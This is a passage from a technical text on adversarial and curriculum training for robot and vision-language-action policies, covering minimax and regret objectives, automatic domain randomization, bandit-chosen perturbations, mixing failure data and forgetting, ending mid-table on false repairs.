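A list of failures describes the frozen policy that engineers searched, so the list goes out of date when they retrain the policy, as RoboCoEvo's recovery programs did. Engineers can instead keep the search running during training. Each time the policy changes, the search adjusts to whatever the policy now gets wrong, and the policy trains on the new scenarios. Researchers usually call a search that learns alongside the policy an adversary.

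People can't record corrections as fast as an adversary finds new failures, so most of these methods use reinforcement learning in a simulator. Researchers developed many of them on mazes and simulated walking robots rather than robot arms.

### The minimax game

With $J(\pi, s)$ as the success rate of policy $\pi$ in scenario $s$, the goal is

$$\max_\pi \min_{s \in S} J(\pi, s).$$

The inner minimisation is the familiar search for the worst scenario. The outer maximisation looks for the policy whose worst scenario is least bad.

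*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version for simulated robots. The adversary is a second policy that pushes the robot as it moves, for example with a force on the foot of a one-legged hopper. At every step, the adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. Each round of training first improves the robot's policy while the adversary stays fixed, then improves the adversary while the robot's policy stays fixed. Most tasks use 500 rounds. The adversary has to keep learning because the robot could otherwise overfit to one pattern of pushes.

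With no disturbance, the best policy trained this way earned 5,854 points on a two-legged walker, compared with 5,418 for ordinary training. It also did better on a second two-legged robot and about the same on three other tasks. Pinto and colleagues then changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground, neither of which had varied in training, and their policies generally kept more of their reward than the ordinary ones. Their policies also did better when a fresh adversary was trained against each finished policy, in effect a renewed search.

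The adversary had learned to push the hopper upward while its foot was on the ground, which reduces friction. The robot had in effect practised on slippery ground, so the friction result is not very surprising.

### Why the adversary drifts towards impossible scenarios

The minimax adversary earns reward for any failure, including failures that no policy could avoid. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained one to build mazes, and it learned to wall off the goal. They also let an adversary twist the hopper's joints, raising the adversary's maximum force from 10% to 100% of the hopper's own strength over 300 rounds. Once the adversary reached full strength, the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

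The objective also stops distinguishing between policies if $S$ contains even one impossible scenario. Every policy has a success rate of zero there, so $\min_s J(\pi, s) = 0$ for every $\pi$. A policy that succeeds in every other scenario gets the same score as one that never moves the arm.

Pinto and colleagues limit the adversary's force, but someone has to choose a limit high enough for the policy to learn much from the adversary and low enough to keep the task possible. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) adjusts the restraint on the adversary during training so that the task gradually gets harder. It reports better results than robust and ordinary baselines on two tasks.

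### Regret

A different remedy is to change what the adversary earns reward for. The regret of a policy in a scenario is the best achievable success rate minus the policy's own:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, s) = J^*(s) - J(\pi, s).$$

Consider three scenes for the cup policy.

| Scene | Best achievable success | Policy's success | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| White light | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Blue light | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
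| Cup out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax adversary picks the cup that is out of reach, because the policy's success rate is lowest there, while an adversary that maximises regret picks the blue light, where the policy could improve the most.

The boundary score $p(1-p)$ also picks the blue light, but it differs from regret on a scenario that a perfect policy would always solve and the current policy never solves. Such a scenario has the maximum regret of 1 but a boundary score of zero, so regret suits training on demonstrations better than training on the policy's own attempts. Rutherford and colleagues cite evidence that training can stall even when it uses true regret, because regret does not always match what the policy can learn from.

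Dennis and colleagues prove that regret avoids the problem with impossible scenarios. If every outcome is a clear success or failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then a policy that minimises its largest regret will do so too. In practice, nobody knows $J^*$, because computing it exactly would require the perfect policy that the engineers are trying to train.

### Four ways to build a curriculum

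Automatic domain randomization avoids estimating regret altogether. Ordinary domain randomization trains a policy in simulated scenes with random settings, drawn from ranges that an engineer has chosen. OpenAI's method in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) adjusts the ranges during training:

1. Start from a single setting based on measurements of the real robot, so that every range has zero width.
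2. Pick one property, such as friction, and fix it at one end of its range. Draw all the others at random from theirs.
3. Record how well the policy does, and average the results once there are enough for that end of the range.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outwards. If it is below a lower threshold, move it back in.

Meanwhile, the policy trains on scenes from the current ranges. The ranges stop growing when the policy starts to fail, which keeps most scenes solvable.

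OpenAI tested this on a physical robot hand that had to turn a block to as many as 50 target positions in a row. After nearly 14 days of training with automatic ranges, the policy averaged 13.3 successes over ten trials, compared with 2.7 for a policy trained with hand-chosen ranges. In simulation, the policy trained with hand-chosen ranges had done slightly better, with 42.5 successes to 40.5. A longer, larger training run with automatic ranges reached 32.0 on the real hand.

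This is direct evidence from manipulation, though the hand-chosen ranges were at a disadvantage because OpenAI had designed them for an earlier version of the hardware and simulator and had not retuned them. Avoiding that retuning is a large part of the method's appeal. The method is only loosely adversarial, because it tests each property at its limits but does not look for harmful combinations. If the cup policy failed only under blue light with the cup at the edge of the table, the average over random cup positions might hide the problem.

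PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, estimates regret with a second robot policy, the antagonist. The adversary builds a scenario, both robot policies attempt it several times, and the estimate is

$$\text{Regret} \approx \max(\text{antagonist's rewards}) - \text{mean}(\text{protagonist's rewards}),$$

where the protagonist is the policy that the engineers want to train. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. Walling off the goal earns the adversary nothing, since both robots then score zero. If finishing faster earns more reward, the adversary does best with the easiest scenario that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the difficulty rises as the protagonist improves.

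On two hard, human-designed mazes, PAIRED policies succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts. Minimax policies succeeded in 10% and 0%, and policies trained on random mazes never succeeded.

The estimate has two weaknesses. It assigns no regret to a solvable scenario that neither policy can solve. Chance also inflates it, because it compares one policy's best attempt with the other's average. If both policies succeed half the time and make four attempts each, the estimate averages $(1 - 0.5^4) - 0.5 \approx 0.44$, although neither policy is better. So to some extent the adversary earns reward for finding scenarios where the policies are inconsistent.

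The adversary is also hard to train because it places many objects before it gets any feedback on the maze. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) adds a reward for varied behaviour, along with other changes, and reports that PAIRED then performs about as well as methods without a learned adversary.

One of those is Prioritized Level Replay, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name. It draws random scenarios, scores each one after an attempt, and returns more often to those with high scores. The score is the average size of the error in the policy's own predictions of its reward. Since a score goes out of date as the policy changes, the method also favours scenarios that it has not tried recently. If $c$ is the number of attempts so far and $C_i$ is the attempt that last used scenario $i$, the probability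 of replaying it is

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the ranking counts and $\rho$ sets the weight on age. Take three scenarios ranked first, second and third, last used 1, 2 and 7 attempts ago, with $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$. Their probabilities are about 50%, 27% and 23%. Without the age term, the third would have had 18%.

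Jiang and colleagues trained policies on 200 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on new levels. Replay did significantly better than uniform sampling on ten of the games. The original version had no guarantee of robustness, but *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) gives one for a modified version that trains only on replayed scenarios and uses new random ones just for scoring. The guarantee holds if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

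Random sampling rarely produces useful scenarios when there are many properties to vary. ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), therefore makes small edits to scenarios that already have high estimated regret. After the policy trains on a maze, the method adds or removes a few blocks, tests the policy on the edited maze, and saves it if its estimated regret is high enough. This assumes that similar scenarios have similar regret, which is plausible for lamp brightness but less so for contact, where a difference of a millimetre can determine whether a plug goes in.

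ACCEL started from empty rooms and built up complex mazes. On mazes much larger than any in training, its policies succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for the replay method and close to zero for the others. On the most difficult terrain for a simulated walker, its policies succeeded only 12% of the time, against 1% for the replay method.

### Regret estimates that track success

The replay method and ACCEL are supposed to find scenarios with high regret. Rutherford and colleagues tested the usual regret estimates on 2,500 maps for a simulated driving robot, spread evenly from maps it never solved to maps it always solved. One common estimate had no correlation with $p(1-p)$ and rose slightly with the success rate. The other had a weak correlation with $p(1-p)$, but was so noisy that it ranked maps the robot had already mastered alongside the useful ones. Much of the training therefore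 used maps from which the robot could learn little more.

Both estimates depend on a network that predicts the robot's future reward. The first takes the highest reward the robot has earned on a map and subtracts the network's average prediction over the attempt. If success earns a reward of 1 and the robot solves a map every time, but the network predicts only 0.7, the estimated regret is 0.3 when the true regret is zero. If the robot has never solved a map and the network correctly predicts zero, the estimate is zero even if a better policy could solve it. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the predictions are poor because the robot sees only part of its surroundings. Manipulation policies often have the same limitation.

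True regret worked well on solvable maps, so the problem is the estimates rather than the objective. ACCEL's results on large mazes are still valid, but they may come more from editing mazes and starting with simple ones than from minimising regret.

Among later papers, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts $p(1-p)$ because of these findings, while *TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) look for better estimates of regret.

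### A bandit that chooses perturbations for a VLA

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, bring an adaptive adversary to VLAs. They call their method RobustVLA, the name that Zhang and colleagues gave to a different method. They test it on 17 perturbation types:

- five errors in the robot's actions, such as random noise, a constant bias and sudden spikes
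- six changes to the camera image, such as dead pixels, blur and rotation
- three changes to the environment, namely external forces, irrelevant objects and lighting
- three changes to the instruction, which alter its words or sentence structure or add distracting text

The policy learns from recorded demonstrations, and the robot makes no attempts during training. The adversary therefore looks for perturbations that increase the training loss, which is the error in reproducing the demonstrated action. Changing the policy's inputs does not change the correct action, so the policy trains on the perturbed image or instruction paired with the original action, and nobody has to record a correction.

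A bandit algorithm decides which type of input perturbation to train on at each step. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines, who has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying the others. Let $r_i$ be the recent increase in loss caused by perturbation type $i$, on a standardised scale, $n_i$ the number of times the bandit has chosen it, and $n$ the total number of choices. The bandit picks the type with the highest value of

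$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}.$$

Suppose that after 100 steps with $\alpha = 1$, the bandit has chosen image rotation 60 times, with an average $r$ of 0.5, and dead pixels 5 times, with an average of 0.1. Rotation scores $0.5 + 0.28 = 0.78$ and dead pixels score $0.1 + 0.96 = 1.06$. The bandit therefore tries dead pixels again, even though rotation has looked more harmful.

A separate part of the method, which does not use the bandit, deals with errors in the robot's actions. It finds the small change to each demonstrated action that increases the loss most and trains the policy on that as well.

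The table gives the success rates of the VLA π0 on LIBERO before and after this training. The random version trains π0 on randomly chosen input perturbations and leaves out the rest of the method.

| Test | π0 | Random perturbations | RobustVLA without the bandit | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 96.0% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Five action types | 44.5% | 44.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
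| Six camera types | 62.6% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 90.0% |
| Three instruction types | 80.9% | 69.3% | 78.4% | 88.5% |
| External force | 37.1% | 31.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Average of all 17 types | 62.6% | 61.8% | 69.3% | 76.6% |

The bandit raises average success by 7.3 percentage points. As expected, none of this gain comes from action errors, where success is the same with and without the bandit. It lowers success in ordinary conditions by half a percentage point, which is smaller than the differences Guo and colleagues saw when they changed the bandit's settings.

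External forces are the most interesting test because the policy did not train on them. The simulator pushed the robot with 200 newtons of force for about five steps at a time. Success rose by 3.7 points, compared with an average of 14.6 points for the other 16 types of perturbation. Guo and colleagues count this as generalisation to an unseen perturbation, but the gain is small. External forces also resemble the action errors in training, because both move the arm away from its intended path.

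In experiments on a physical arm, Guo and colleagues left out external forces to avoid damaging the robot. Under the other kinds of perturbation, π0 succeeded on one task 37.5% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the policy trained with the adversary, when both had 25 demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, π0 reached only 65.0%, so training with perturbations improved success more than adding 75 ordinary demonstrations did.

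The method suits failures caused by changes that don't alter the correct action, such as blue light or an unusual instruction. It can't repair a failure caused by a new plug shape that requires a different movement. The bandit could also run into the minimax problem. Its reward compares the loss on a perturbed input with the loss on the ordinary one, as if the policy could always do equally well on both. If a perturbation turned the image black, the loss would stay high however long the policy trained, and the bandit would keep selecting that perturbation. Engineers have to prevent this by choosing perturbations that leave the task possible.

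### Cycling, forgetting and collapse

An adversary and a policy can keep changing without the policy becoming more robust. Suppose training under blue light raises the cup policy's success there from 10% to 90% but lowers its success under green light from 80% to 30%. The adversary then switches to green. Training under green restores success there to 80% but lowers success under blue to 20%, so the adversary switches back. The policy overcomes the current adversary in every round, but its worst case is no better after ten rounds than after one. The regret guarantees don't rule this out, because they apply only at an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training may never reach one. Iterated adversarial training in Go raises the same concern.

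Forgetting can also happen without a cycle. If the adversary moves from lamps to camera positions and never returns, the policy may gradually lose what it learned about lamps, and the loss won't show up in the adversary's results. The age term in Prioritized Level Replay helps by bringing back old scenarios, as long as they are still in its memory. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) trains against a population of adversaries, which makes it harder for the policy to specialise against a single opponent. Engineers can also save copies of the adversary at intervals and test the current policy against all of them.

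Collapse means the adversary settles on one perturbation type. If changing the lamp reduces success to 10% and moving the camera reduces it to 40%, an adversary that minimizes the success rate will use only the lamp. If the policy never fully learns to handle lamp changes, it may never train on camera positions. Jiang and colleagues warn that replay can narrow to a few scenarios in this way unless a scenario's score falls as the policy revisits it. Parker-Holder and colleagues did nothing to encourage variety in ACCEL, but they expect that larger problems, such as three-dimensional control, will require doing so.

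The bandit's exploration term counteracts collapse, but too much exploration wastes training on harmless perturbations. Guo and colleagues suggest raising $\alpha$ if the choices become too concentrated and lowering it if they switch too often. To notice either problem, engineers need to record how often the adversary uses each perturbation type, because the average training reward can rise steadily while the adversary leaves most types unused.

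## Mixing failure data with ordinary data

Engineers have to decide how much of the training data should be corrections, whether those come from people, planners or the robot's own practice. Training only on corrections is risky. The cup policy uses the same parameters under white light and blue light, so an update that improves its grasp under blue light also changes its grasp under white light. If that change is harmful, the blue-light recordings contain nothing to correct it.

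The extreme case is to train a policy on one task after another without returning to the old data. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports that when a VLA learned a series of real-robot tasks this way, its success on the two earliest tasks fell to 20% and 0%, a loss known as catastrophic forgetting.

Failure data can also differ from ordinary data in ways unrelated to the failure. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), people recorded the original demonstrations with the robot inside a cage and the corrections without one. Training on the corrections alone made the policy worse, partly because the policy could pick up accidental differences between the two settings. Training on a mixture of the corrections and the robot's own actions worked better.

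### The weight of one failure

Let $\alpha$ be the share of training examples that come from failure data. The training distribution is then

$$p_{\text{train}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{nominal}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{failure}},$$

and training minimises the same mixture of the two losses, $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{nominal}} + \alpha L_{\text{failure}}$.

With $N_n$ nominal trajectories, each one receives a share $(1-\alpha)/N_n$ of the training. With $N_f$ failure trajectories, each of those receives $\alpha/N_f$. Dividing the second by the first gives the weight of one failure trajectory relative to one nominal trajectory:

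$$w = \frac{\alpha/N_f}{(1-\alpha)/N_n} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{N_n}{N_f}.$$

Suppose the engineers have 3,000 nominal trajectories and 300 failure trajectories and choose $\alpha = 0.2$. Then $w = 0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$. The table shows the effect over 30,000 draws from the data.

| Failure share $\alpha$ | Weight $w$ | Uses of each nominal trajectory | Uses of each failure trajectory |
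|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% (all trajectories equal) | 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 8 | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50 |

A seemingly modest share of failure data can therefore mean heavy repetition. With only 30 failure trajectories, training at $\alpha = 0.2$ would use each one 200 times, and the policy might memorise them.

The formula assumes that training draws whole trajectories, or that all trajectories are equally long. If training draws single time steps, longer trajectories count for more. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed human recovery demonstrations with the original LIBERO data. The recoveries made up 34.0% of the trajectories but 39.9% of the time steps.

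The share matters most where the two kinds of data show different actions for the same observation $o$. A policy that fits the mixture exactly will follow the failure data there with probability

$$\frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{failure}}(o)}{(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{nominal}}(o) + \alpha\,p_{\text{failure}}(o)}.$$

Suppose the gripper is just above the cup, and this view is twice as common in the nominal data as in the recoveries. In the nominal demonstrations the gripper goes down to grasp, while in the recoveries it backs away first. The policy would back away 11% of the time with $\alpha = 0.2$ and 33% of the time with $\alpha = 0.5$, even though nothing has gone wrong.

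Real policies do something similar. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares two ways of collecting corrections by counting unnecessary recovery movements in 120 successful episodes for each. Policies trained on corrections that people made after a mistake produced 214 such movements, compared with 21 for policies trained on corrections made in advance. The success rate doesn't reflect this difference because all these episodes succeeded.

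### Shares in practice

Papers vary widely in how much failure or recovery data they mix with ordinary data. Majumdar and colleagues mixed 80% original data with 20% new data, while Qi and colleagues used equal amounts of ordinary demonstrations and recoveries. For *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 200 ordinary demonstrations and 50 recoveries for each real task, so recoveries made up 20% of the trajectories.

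Other teams don't choose a share of failure data. The HG-DAgger sampler in *I3L* (2026) gives every eligible starting point in the demonstrations and human corrections the same chance, so the failure share grows as corrections accumulate. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding competition, describes weighting individual frames, with the highest weight for human corrections and a low weight for stretches in which the policy was doing fine. The winner of another competition, described in *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), used quotas to keep nominal demonstrations in every training batch. The quotas guard against long runs of failure data, which could cause forgetting even if the share is right on average.

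None of these choices rests on a good comparison. The experiment an engineer would want takes one generalist policy and one fixed set of failure data, varies only $\alpha$, and reports both nominal performance and success on held-out failures. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. The nearest ones vary the share of something else:

- *FineVLA* (2026) reports on seven mixtures of brief and detailed instructions. In one setting, success on the easier tests was 71.8% with brief instructions only, 86.8% with equal shares and 78.3% with detailed instructions only.
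- Chen and colleagues varied the share of simulated and real demonstrations for π0.5 from 0.1 to 0.9, with the data fixed. Middle values worked best.
- *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) compares mixtures of original demonstrations and relabelled segments for Octo, a generalist policy. With a 1:2 ratio, Octo reached 89% on single goals with new wording, against 69% with 1:1.5. On pairs of goals, the 1:1.5 ratio was slightly ahead, 33% to 30%.

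In the first two, mixing failure data with ordinary data worked better than using either kind alone, but that doesn't show what share of failures is best. The third suggests that the best share may depend on the test.

When Liufu and colleagues doubled the number of recoveries in the training data, their full method's average success on two real tasks in ordinary conditions rose from 40% to 70%. Quadrupling the recoveries raised it to 80%. When a person disturbed the robot, average success rose from 30% to 65% and then 75%. If the number of ordinary demonstrations stayed at 200, the recovery share went from 20% to 33% to 50%. But the number of different recoveries grew too, so the gains could come from the larger share, the more varied data, or both. Each average also covers only 20 attempts.

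The content of the failure data can matter more than its share. When Liufu and colleagues added complete recordings of failures and recoveries to the training data, their policy's ordinary success rate at folding a towel fell from 40% to zero, with ten attempts in each condition. When they kept only the part of each recording after the mistake, the rate stayed at 40%. They argue that a policy trained on complete recordings learns to treat the mistake as the cue for the correction. But their policy sees only the current moment, so a simpler explanation is that it copied the mistakes. With four times as much recovery data, training on complete recordings gave 70% success when each step was labeled by how good it was, and 20% without the labels.

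### Ways to limit forgetting

The most reliable remedy for forgetting is replay, continuing to train on some of the old data. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tests replay on sequences of ten LIBERO tasks and measures forgetting as the average drop in a task's success rate between the time the policy learns it and later stages of training. On tasks with different objects, forgetting without replay was 70 percentage points for π0 and 75 for GR00T N1.5. Keeping about 20% of each old task's data reduced forgetting to roughly zero for both. EWC, which penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, barely helped.

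When only 2% of the old data was replayed, forgetting averaged 10 to 20 points for the two VLAs and 40 to 50 points for smaller policies without pretraining. With 0.2%, all of them forgot nearly everything. Lost skills were often easy to restore. π0 regained its best performance on a task in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, although this used all the old data for that task. These experiments add new tasks, each with its own instruction. A failure found by search usually has the same instruction as the ordinary task, so the policy has to use its other observations to distinguish the two situations, and the amount of replay needed to limit forgetting could be different.

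Which old data the engineers keep also matters. A grasp may take one second of a 30-second attempt, so drawing time steps uniformly rarely replays the grasp. *PHASER* (2026) divides the memory equally among the phases of a task and favours those most at risk. Average success was up to 31% higher than with uniform replay of the same amount of data.

Other remedies limit how far the policy can move. Suppose the original parameters $\theta_0$ minimise the nominal loss. For a small change $\Delta$,

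$$L_{\text{nominal}}(\theta_0 + \Delta) \approx L_{\text{nominal}}(\theta_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. There is no first-order term because $\theta_0$ is at a minimum, so halving the change cuts the damage to a quarter. The loss on failures is not at its minimum, and halving a small change gives up only about half of the improvement there.

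A low learning rate keeps $\Delta$ small by making each update smaller. Engineers can also set a different rate for each part of the model. Liu and colleagues froze the visual encoder and trained the language model at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the part that produces actions.

Weight averaging shrinks the parameter change after training by replacing the retrained parameters $\theta'$ with $(1-\lambda)\theta_0 + \lambda\theta'$. If both losses are quadratic between the two points and $\theta'$ minimises the loss on failures, $\lambda = 0.5$ keeps three quarters of the improvement on failures and only a quarter of the damage on ordinary data. Real networks may not meet these assumptions, but engineers can test several values of $\lambda$ without more training.

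An adapter instead restricts how the policy's weights can change. In LoRA, the common version, each large weight matrix $W$ stays frozen and training learns a correction $BA$ that is added to it, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 32 has 1.6% as many numbers to train as the full matrix. Removing the adapter restores the old policy exactly, but while it is in place it affects the policy's response to every observation, so it can still harm ordinary behaviour.

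*ReCoVLA* (2026) avoids this by keeping the VLA frozen and using a separate recovery policy, which adds its own movements only when a detector recognises a known type of failure with enough confidence. Ordinary behaviour then changes only after a false alarm, but the recovery policy doesn't respond to failures the detector misses.

Many small updates can cause forgetting even when one large update on the same data doesn't. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) compares the two approaches on a small policy that corrects a robot's movements during an insertion task. The policy succeeded every time when it was trained once on 50 corrections, but always failed by inserting too high when it was trained on 20 and then updated after every ten more. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) describes a more cautious method, close to the original DAgger, which retrains from scratch on all the data after each round.

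### STRONG-VLA: robustness first, ordinary data last

Engineers can also change $\alpha$ during training. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that the two kinds of data conflict, because perturbed data train the policy to ignore details that may be corrupt, while ordinary data train it to attend to fine detail. They therefore train the policy in two stages.

The first stage lasts 50,000 steps and perturbs the instructions and then the camera images, making the changes more frequent and more severe as training goes on. The second stage trains for 8,000 steps on only unperturbed demonstrations, at a tenth of the learning rate. The correct actions stay the same throughout. The perturbations come from a fixed list, not from a search for failures.

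The table gives OpenVLA's success rates on LIBERO with parts of the method removed. "New" perturbations are types that Xie and colleagues kept out of training.

| Training | Text, trained types | Text, new types | Images, trained types | Images, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.1% | 44.9% | 47.0% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary and perturbed data together | 65.6% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
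| First stage only | 60.3% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 64.8% |
| Both stages, no gradual increase | 62.6% | 51.9% | 46.1% | 64.4% |
| Full method | 68.1% | 55.8% | 51.3% | 68.6% |

The second stage raises success under every kind of perturbation even though it contains no perturbed data, so 8,000 steps of ordinary training didn't erase the robustness. But the full method beats simple mixing by only about three points on text and one point or less on images. On all four tests, mixing beats the two-stage version without the gradual increase, so separating the stages is not enough by itself to outperform mixing.

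The evidence for a conflict between the two kinds of data is weak too. Xie and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the directions in which ordinary and perturbed data push the parameters. A negative value would indicate a conflict. For the original model, the similarity was 0.09 with perturbed text and 0.51 with perturbed images, so a small training step that helped with one kind of data would tend to help slightly with the other. Part of the benefit may come from finishing at a low learning rate. This could be tested by training the mixed version for the same final 8,000 steps at that rate, but on mixed data.

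Xie and colleagues also write that mixing lowers success in ordinary conditions, but their ablation table doesn't report that measure. With the full method, success in ordinary conditions fell by 1.0 point for OpenVLA and 0.75 points for OpenVLA-OFT, and rose by 2.75 points for π0. The rise may come from additional training on ordinary demonstrations.

### Does robustness cost ordinary skill?

These small losses contrast with an earlier, much more pessimistic result. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, built a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognizes hand gestures that switch the robot on and off, and another uses distance readings from a laser scanner to select one of seven movements.

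They trained the gesture network on images altered to mislead it. Adversarial training of this kind minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\mu\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \mu),\, y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ the correct answer and $\mu$ a change of at most $\varepsilon$ brightness steps (out of 255) to each pixel. For the following network, they instead required a guarantee that it would never drive forward when the scanner showed an obstacle close ahead. Stricter levels of the guarantee covered more possible readings. They then tested each network in seven physical scenarios.

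| Network and training | Accuracy on ordinary data | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures, ordinary | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Following, ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 scenarios completed |
| Following, level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Following, level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
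| Following, level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary following network did best on the robot, but certain patterns of readings would make it drive forward into a large object 10 cm away. The guarantee removed that danger but made the robot worse at its job. At levels 1 and 2, the robot failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those the guarantee covered.

A year later, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested 456 models to see whether newer techniques had solved the problem. It kept the two earlier tasks and added simulated driving. Most models with ordinary training completed all 200 drives in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. No model trained against large pixel changes could drive safely. Adversarial training also made driving much worse in autumn, a season absent from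 the training data.

They conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. Their gesture results don't support this if both changes are measured in percentage points. Training a ResNet50 with $\varepsilon = 4$ lowered its accuracy on new, ordinary images from 93.5% to 68.6%, but raised its accuracy under attack from 2.3% to 77.0%. The conclusion makes more sense if it compares the accuracy lost with the few points that newer techniques recover.

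Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If a fraction $q$ of the images are adversarial, the robust ResNet50 is more accurate overall when

$$74.7\,q > 24.9\,(1-q),$$

which means $q > 25\%$. Few robots would face attacks that often, so the practical advice against this training is sound. But there is an exception in Lechner and colleagues' own results. Their largest vision transformer, trained with $\varepsilon = 8$ and small disturbances to its weights, reached 88.9% on ordinary images and 89.7% under attack. With ordinary training, the same model reached 85.9% and 20.8%. It lost nothing compared with its own baseline, though a smaller transformer with ordinary training still did better on ordinary images, at 94.1%.

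Recent VLA results fit this exception better than the rule. Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA lost only half a point in ordinary conditions, about as little as STRONG-VLA. Several differences could explain these small losses.

The first is the perturbation. A change of two brightness steps is invisible to people, but the attack chooses the worst direction for every pixel at once. Coloured light or a rotated camera changes the image far more, but VLA training usually samples such changes from a short list, which makes the adversary weaker. Severity still matters, since OpenVLA after STRONG-VLA training succeeded 65.0% of the time under moderate image noise and 1.0% under the stronger noise of another test.

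Pretraining and size probably help too. The 2021 gesture network was trained on 1,825 images, and the network for the following task on 2,705 laser scans. OpenVLA, by contrast, has seven billion parameters and extensive pretraining. Lechner and colleagues' larger image models also tended to cope better with adversarial training, especially when the training disturbed the weights as well.

"Ordinary conditions" differ between studies. The wheeled robot had to cope with sunlight, face masks and narrow hallways. VLA studies mostly measure ordinary performance on the same simulated LIBERO tasks that supplied the demonstrations, where a policy can do well with little skill beyond what those tasks require. On a real arm, STRONG-VLA's success at placing a cube on a plate without any perturbation fell from eight in ten to six in ten. The drop could easily be chance, but there were too few attempts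 to rule out a real loss.

The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible. Lechner and colleagues show that training small networks against worst-case pixel changes, or for strict guarantees, can greatly reduce their performance under ordinary conditions, but they don't show that every kind of failure data has this effect. Ordinary performance can also fall without pixel attacks, as it did on the normal plug in Goel and colleagues' experiments.

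### Lost skills behind a steady average

Average nominal performance may change little after retraining even when one skill gets much worse. For example, suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time on each of 20 tasks. If retraining raises the success rate to 97% on 19 tasks and lowers it to 57% on the other, the average is still 95%.

Liu and colleagues' results show a milder case. OpenVLA-OFT's average success over four sets of LIBERO tasks fell from 97.1% to 96.6% after retraining with recovery data. Success rose on two of the sets but fell from 94.5% to 91.6% on LIBERO-100, which contains 100 of the 130 tasks but counts for only a quarter of the average. If every task counts equally, success fell from 95.3% to 93.1%, more than four times the published drop. Success at recovering from failures, averaged over the four sets in their table, rose only from 23.0% to 25.4%. The retrained version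 also had a frozen visual encoder, unlike the original, so the recovery data may not be the only cause of the loss.

Engineers can look for lost skills by comparing the success rate on each task before and after retraining, but they need enough attempts per task. If 20 tasks all still have a true success rate of 95% and each gets ten attempts, one or two will show eight successes or fewer by chance. The lowest-scoring tasks therefore need a rerun, just as found failures do.

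It helps to divide the nominal test by conditions such as lighting, as well as by task. Lechner and colleagues' following robot failed in situations close to those its extra training covered. So a cup policy retrained to work under strong blue light might get worse under slightly bluish daylight. A nominal test with only white-light attempts would miss this, however many tasks it included.

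## How a policy can pass the search without becoming more robust

There are four common kinds of false repair, in which the retrained policy passes the search without becoming more robust. A test that exposes one may miss the others.

| False repair | Example with the cup policy | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising the found scenarios | It has learned the movements for the blue-lit scenes in its training data | Held-out failures that are not close copies of the training ones |
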